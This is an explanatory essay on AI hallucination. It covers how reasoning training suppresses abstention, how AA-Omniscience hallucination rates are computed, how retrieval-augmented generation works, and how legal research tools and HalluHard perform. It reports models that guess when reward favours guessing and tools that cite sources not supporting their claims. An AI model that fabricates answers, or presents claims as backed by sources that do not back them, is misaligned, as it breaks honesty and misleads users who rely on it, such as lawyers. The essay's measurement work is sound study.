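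Reasoning training usually rewards a model when its final answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested how this affects models' responses to problems that cannot be answered because necessary information is missing. Standard training cut the models' rate of declining such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, with "I don't know" as the correct reply, the models regained much of their ability to decline. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reasoning itself.

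*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a wider range of questions, including some with too little context or with false premises. Training for reasoning made models about 24% worse at abstaining, on average. This also matters for ambiguous phrases, since a model that has learned to always give a final answer will pick one meaning when it should ask which one the user meant.

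### What the AA-Omniscience figures mean

AA-Omniscience comes closer than most tests to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but gives no numerical confidence threshold. A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, an answer of 24.8 million Btu per short ton is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28 is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the reply counts as not attempting the question.

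The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero.

The test's hallucination rate is a separate figure:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

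The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a false answer. It excludes correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses freely | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| Declines most doubtful questions | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Declines too much | 30 | 5 | 65 | 7% | 25 |
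| Has learned more facts | 85 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 75 |

The second model improves on the first simply by abstaining. The third has an even lower hallucination rate, but it loses 20 correct answers to avoid five wrong ones. The last model gives as many false answers as the second and answers far more questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate is more than three times as high because it declines so few questions.

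Real models show the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a rate of 51%. Argon therefore gave about 7 or 8 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Astra about 19. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, Argon scored 42 and Astra 43. Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If each wrong answer lost three points, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6, unless Astra became more cautious when told of the higher penalty.

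Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models in late 2026. In November, it gave false answers to 4.2% of the questions it did not answer correctly, though *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes this as the model hallucinating 4.2% of the time. If Carbon answered half of all the questions correctly, its false answers would make up 2.1% of the total.

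The reasoning setting also matters. Artificial Analysis lists the lowest hallucination rate, rounded to 4%, for Carbon with medium reasoning, and gives Argon 4% with high reasoning. When Carbon launched in October, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. At the same time, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Carbon with high reasoning first on the overall AA-Omniscience score. So Carbon's lowest hallucination rate and its launch score may well come from different reasoning settings.

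The fall in Argon's hallucination rate from 15% to 4% in about two months is hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions during that time, but removing questions that Argon had answered correctly wouldn't lower the rate, because the rate doesn't count correct answers. Either the removed questions included many that Argon got wrong, or something else changed in the model or the test.

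Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the top score, 67, with 79% accuracy. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Carbon answered at most 4.2% of the questions incorrectly, so it gives far fewer false answers than Fable. Fable still scores higher because each mistake subtracts one point, and its additional correct answers outnumber its additional wrong ones.

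Very small models can have low rates too. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. Models of that size can't store many expert-level facts, so they must be declining to answer nearly all the questions they don't know, which make up most of the test.

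The questions are hard by design, so none of these rates predicts how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. The rates also measure almost only fabrication. Jackson and colleagues' question-writing program revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. This makes answers easier to mark fairly, but it removes the questions on which a model would have to work out what the user means.

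## Looking answers up before replying

A model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday can still get it right if it finds a page with the date on it. Retrieval means fetching documents, by search or from a database, for a model to read before it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to swapping a closed-book exam for an open-book one. A typical system works in four steps:

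1. The model, or a separate program, turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search program compares the query with a large collection of passages and returns the few that match best.
3. The software puts those passages into the prompt next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and cites them.

The search program can match words or vectors. Word matching scores a passage by how often it contains the words in the query. BM25, the standard method, also gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the length of the passage. In vector matching, a network turns the query and every passage into vectors, and the program returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Vector matching can match "being sick" with a page that only uses the word "vomiting", which word matching can't do.

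A model may not follow the passages it retrieves. They are added to the prompt as tokens, and the model combines them with what it learned in pretraining. Magesh and colleagues warn that when a retrieved page gives a special rule, a model that has seen far more text about the general rule may follow the general rule instead.

A citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited page either. Magesh and colleagues noticed that a research tool from Westlaw, a legal database, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any to overruled cases. If so, lawyers were missing the citations they most needed to check.

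### Averaging over passages

The name "retrieval-augmented generation", usually shortened to RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and connected a search program to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. The model read the question with one passage at a time, and the system averaged the results:

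p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer and *z* is a passage. The sum runs over the best-matching passages, five or ten during training. p(*z* | *x*) is the weight the search program gives a passage, and p(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability of the answer when the model reads the question with that passage. The weight is proportional to *e* raised to the dot product of the passage and question vectors, so it is the same softmax that attention uses.

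Suppose someone asks what throwing up means, and the search returns a medical page with a weight of 70% and a page on juggling with a weight of 30%. If the model gives "vomiting" a probability of 95% after reading the medical page and 20% after reading the juggling page, the answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 73%. If the weights were reversed, the overall probability would drop to about 43%, even though the language model is the same.

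Lewis and colleagues trained the system only on questions and answers, without labels showing which passages were the right ones. They used the usual logarithmic penalty, so passages that made the right answer more probable gained weight. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system got 44.5% exactly right, while T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, got 34.5% without retrieval. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue written by BART with retrieval and one by BART alone. They judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and plain BART in 7.1%.

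The system still used its memory, correctly answering 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another version, each token could draw on a different passage. When that version wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage dominated as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights on the passages evened out, apparently because the model could finish the title without them.

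Current assistants generally put several passages into one prompt instead of computing this average. The model can then compare the passages and combine facts from different pages, but an irrelevant passage can also affect everything it writes, much as an irrelevant mention of koalas can.

### Deciding when to search

Lewis and colleagues' system ran a search for every question, which is unnecessary for some requests, such as writing a limerick. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes a later model that writes "reflection tokens" to mark whether retrieval would help and to assess its own output. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) lists a method that adapts retrieval to the complexity of the question.

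Today's assistants usually treat search as a tool. The model writes a search request in a fixed format, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from this longer text, and may write an answer, a better query or a request to open one of the pages. The model therefore decides to search by predicting tokens, just as it produces any other text, and post-training shapes that decision with examples and rewards.

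In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used such a loop to check other models' claims. A language model writes a search query, gets five results and decides whether they are enough to judge the claim. If they aren't, it writes a new query, for up to five rounds.

The main weakness of looking answers up is that a model may not recognise when it needs to. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suspect that obscure real items appear in the training text just enough to make a model guess. If so, a model that searches only when a name looks unfamiliar could also skip the search for these items.

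"Throwing up" looks as familiar as a phrase can. A model that misreads it has no obvious reason to open a dictionary.

### "Throw" and "up" in a search box

If the model does search, a dictionary entry for "throw up" settles the question. The trouble is getting to that entry.

In BM25, a word's weight is roughly ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word.

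| Word | Passages that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| up | 400,000 | 0.9 |
| ball | 20,000 | 3.9 |
| throw | 5,000 | 5.3 |
| vomit | 500 | 7.6 |

A search for "throw", "ball" and "up" will mostly return pages about throwing balls, because search programs give little weight to words as common as "up", and some ignore them altogether. "Vomit" would be the most useful search term, but a model that has misread the phrase won't include it. The model may then retrieve a coaching page on how to throw a ball higher, which seems to confirm the misreading and which the model can cite.

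Vector matching avoids the problem only if the vectors capture the phrase's meaning. The network that produces them is also a language model, often much smaller than the chatbot it serves. Either way, retrieval is supposed to correct how the phrase is interpreted, but it depends on that interpretation to find the right text.

The model can reduce the risk of confusion by searching for "throw up" as an exact phrase, looking up each half of the comparison separately, or sending the user's question unchanged. It still has to choose among the meanings it finds, since a full dictionary entry also covers throwing up a wall and throwing up a career.

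Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis, has made this kind of mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked it to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a morally wrongful act while mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding legal term with an unrelated meaning.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, found the same thing on a larger scale when they asked about unemployment insurance. Both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often cited laws from other fields, such as employment discrimination, that contained similar keywords. Westlaw's results were probably made worse by its 300-character query limit, which forced the researchers to cut much of the context that explained each question.

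### Empty searches, jokes and a hippo

When a search finds nothing, a system may wrongly answer "no". Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research system for statutes, on whether particular states had particular unemployment rules. To save computing time, they first filtered the statutes by keyword, which sometimes removed provisions with unusual wording. STARA missed 69 rules, 24 of them on two questions. Some states had put the rule in a regulation, and STARA didn't search regulations. "I found no such rule in the statutes" would have been true in all these cases, but the test allowed only yes or no.

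Finding a matching page can lead to a worse answer. In May 2024, Google's AI summary advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. People traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. As with the *Encanto* sequel, the search had found a page that answered the question, and the summary repeated it accurately. But this time the model repeated the page even though any large model has learned that glue isn't food, so it hardly needed better sources to avoid the mistake.

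A search can also return a model's own invention as a source. In June 2023, an Anthropic employee made a slide on how to reduce hallucinations by letting the company's model, Claude, say when it doesn't know the answer. The example was a question about the heaviest hippo of all time, which Claude had answered by inventing a 9,000-pound animal called Gustav. A colleague checked in August and found no record of Gustav, or of any hippo known to be the heaviest ever.

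By late November, a website had an article that presented the record-holding hippo as real. The colleague thinks someone reposted the slides on a blog with a newly generated answer that named the hippo Humphrey, and someone else used a language model to turn that post into the article. Amazon's Alexa cited the website for a while. For some months, Google called the hippo Hubert and cited Anthropic's guide to writing prompts.

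In May 2025, Google's summary no longer gave a name but still placed the hippo in Germany, where the fictional Gustav had lived in Munich's zoo. Claude Opus 4, told not to search, answered correctly five times out of five. Search made Google's answer worse and made it look better supported. Several pages described such a hippo as real, but only because they all traced back to the same slide.

Even an excellent source doesn't help if the model misreads it. Magesh and colleagues list Westlaw answers that reported court rulings backwards. In *Robers v. United States*, for example, the Supreme Court held that returning the collateral for a fraudulent loan doesn't count as returning part of the loan money, but the tool cited the case for the opposite rule. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered that the "undue burden" standard still applied to state abortion laws. It cited three articles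 about the Supreme Court overturning that standard, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Legal opinions are easy to misread in this way because judges set out views they go on to reject. For one Alaskan case, Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's ruling, which the state's supreme court had described and then reversed. A retrieval system that passes on only short extracts could make this mistake more likely, since the reversal may come several pages after the description.

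### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard measures how much web search helps on hard questions. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each one, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Models have to cite a source for each factual claim. A program then looks for the source, reads its full text where it can, and checks whether the source supports the claim.

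For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that have a wrong reference or a source that doesn't support them. A true statement with a bad citation therefore counts as a hallucination. For programming, the rate is the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or similar item.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
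|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT's by a bit less than a third. But GPT's rate on legal cases and Claude's rate on programming rose slightly.

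Search prevented most citations of invented papers, but the models still often attributed claims to real papers that didn't support them. On the research questions, GPT's share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

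One reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, whose text is easier to read. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing easier sources.

The checker also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about the content 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This agreement is high enough to trust a fall from 84% to 30%, but not a difference of two or three points.

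A model can also repeat its own mistakes later in a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply turned up again in later replies. The first reply is part of the prompt for the later ones, and it can serve as a source much as the hippo article did.

Newer models also do better even when they can't search. Without search, GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% and GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 53.8%, 11 points lower. Giving GPT-5.2-thinking a search tool cut its average by almost 16 more points, so adding search helped more than switching to the newer model.

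SimpleQA is a test made up of short questions that are hard on purpose. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Roughly 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong, so there is little room to improve on that score. The smaller reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right without web search. The two versions also differ in ability, but search must account for most of such a wide gap.

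Google's FACTS benchmark also shows that search tools help, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The article cautions that Google wrote the test and a Google model scored highest.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in February 2024 that it reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions that they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

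Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refused to answer much more often, on more than 60% of the questions.

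LexisNexis replied, in a statement that Legal Dive published, that its own data suggested a much lower rate. It also explained that its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" meant that a user can follow the link to the cited document. An answer with working links could still state the opposite of what a court ruled.

beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that these results seem to come from older versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that errors can still reach court when lawyers use the newer tool.

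Afane and colleagues, who include one of the Stanford study's authors, published a partial update in March 2026. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law, Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while an ordinary retrieval system had scored 66%. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, whereas Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that existed. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

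STARA scored 83%, and 92% after corrections. The reference answers came from government lawyers, and 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives turned out to be real laws that the lawyers had missed. The commercial tools' scores would rise too if someone checked all their answers, but probably not by much. In a check of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also built STARA, so the results should be read with some care. STARA is also slower, taking hours to survey fifty states where the commercial tools take minutes.

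The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods, BM25 and a vector method called E5. They asked 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support.

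| Model and search method | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 48.3% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did much better with plain word matching. Llama, a small open model, did better with it on one body of law and worse on the other, so neither method is always better.

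The rates are much lower when counted per claim. GPT-5 with BM25 averaged about 18 claims per answer on data protection, and only 1.5% of those claims lacked support, but a fifth of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A vendor could accurately advertise either figure, including the smaller one. Das and colleagues also report stricter rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts. Some of these are higher than the overall rates, which is impossible under their definitions, so the strict figures are best ignored.

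They wrote another 142 questions with legal experts to check the results, which were especially bad for questions with a false premise. Magesh and colleagues had seen this earlier, when a user asked about Justice Ginsburg's dissent in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and added other false details. A tool that builds its query on a false premise searches for pages that fit the premise, just as it would with a misreading.

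### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval helps most with facts that a model is unlikely to learn in pretraining. A model can easily fail to learn a birthday that appears in one obituary, but a search program needs only that one page. Kandpal and colleagues found that with retrieval, a model's accuracy on trivia depended less on how many training documents had covered the fact. The test on pairs of similar scientists also suggests that supplying the facts helps, since the errors almost vanished when the prompt included both profiles.

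| Error | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|
| Published fact that the model never learned | Removes most, if the model searches |
| Fact that the model learned but fails to recall | Removes most, if the right page is in the prompt |
| Invented reference | Removes most |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Reduces, by very different amounts |
| Fact that nobody has published | Leaves it, unless the model admits that it found nothing |
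| Falsehood that is common on the web | Leaves it, and may add new ones |
| Rare idiom that the model never learned | Removes it, if the query keeps the whole phrase |
| Familiar phrase that the model misreads | Often leaves it |
| Question with two possible meanings | Leaves it, because the model should ask |

The rows on idioms and familiar phrases are inferences, since none of these tests measured retrieval on ordinary word senses. The leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, doesn't measure this either, because it tests whether models stay faithful to the documents they are given. A model that faithfully summarised a coaching page would pass even if the user had asked about vomiting.

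A better test would give a model a search tool and a list of phrases, some common and some regional, and record whether it searched, what it searched for and which meaning the returned pages used. Searching for the regional idioms but answering without a search on "throw up" would usually be sensible. This would go wrong only in the few replies where the model misread the familiar phrase, because it wouldn't run the search that could correct the mistake.
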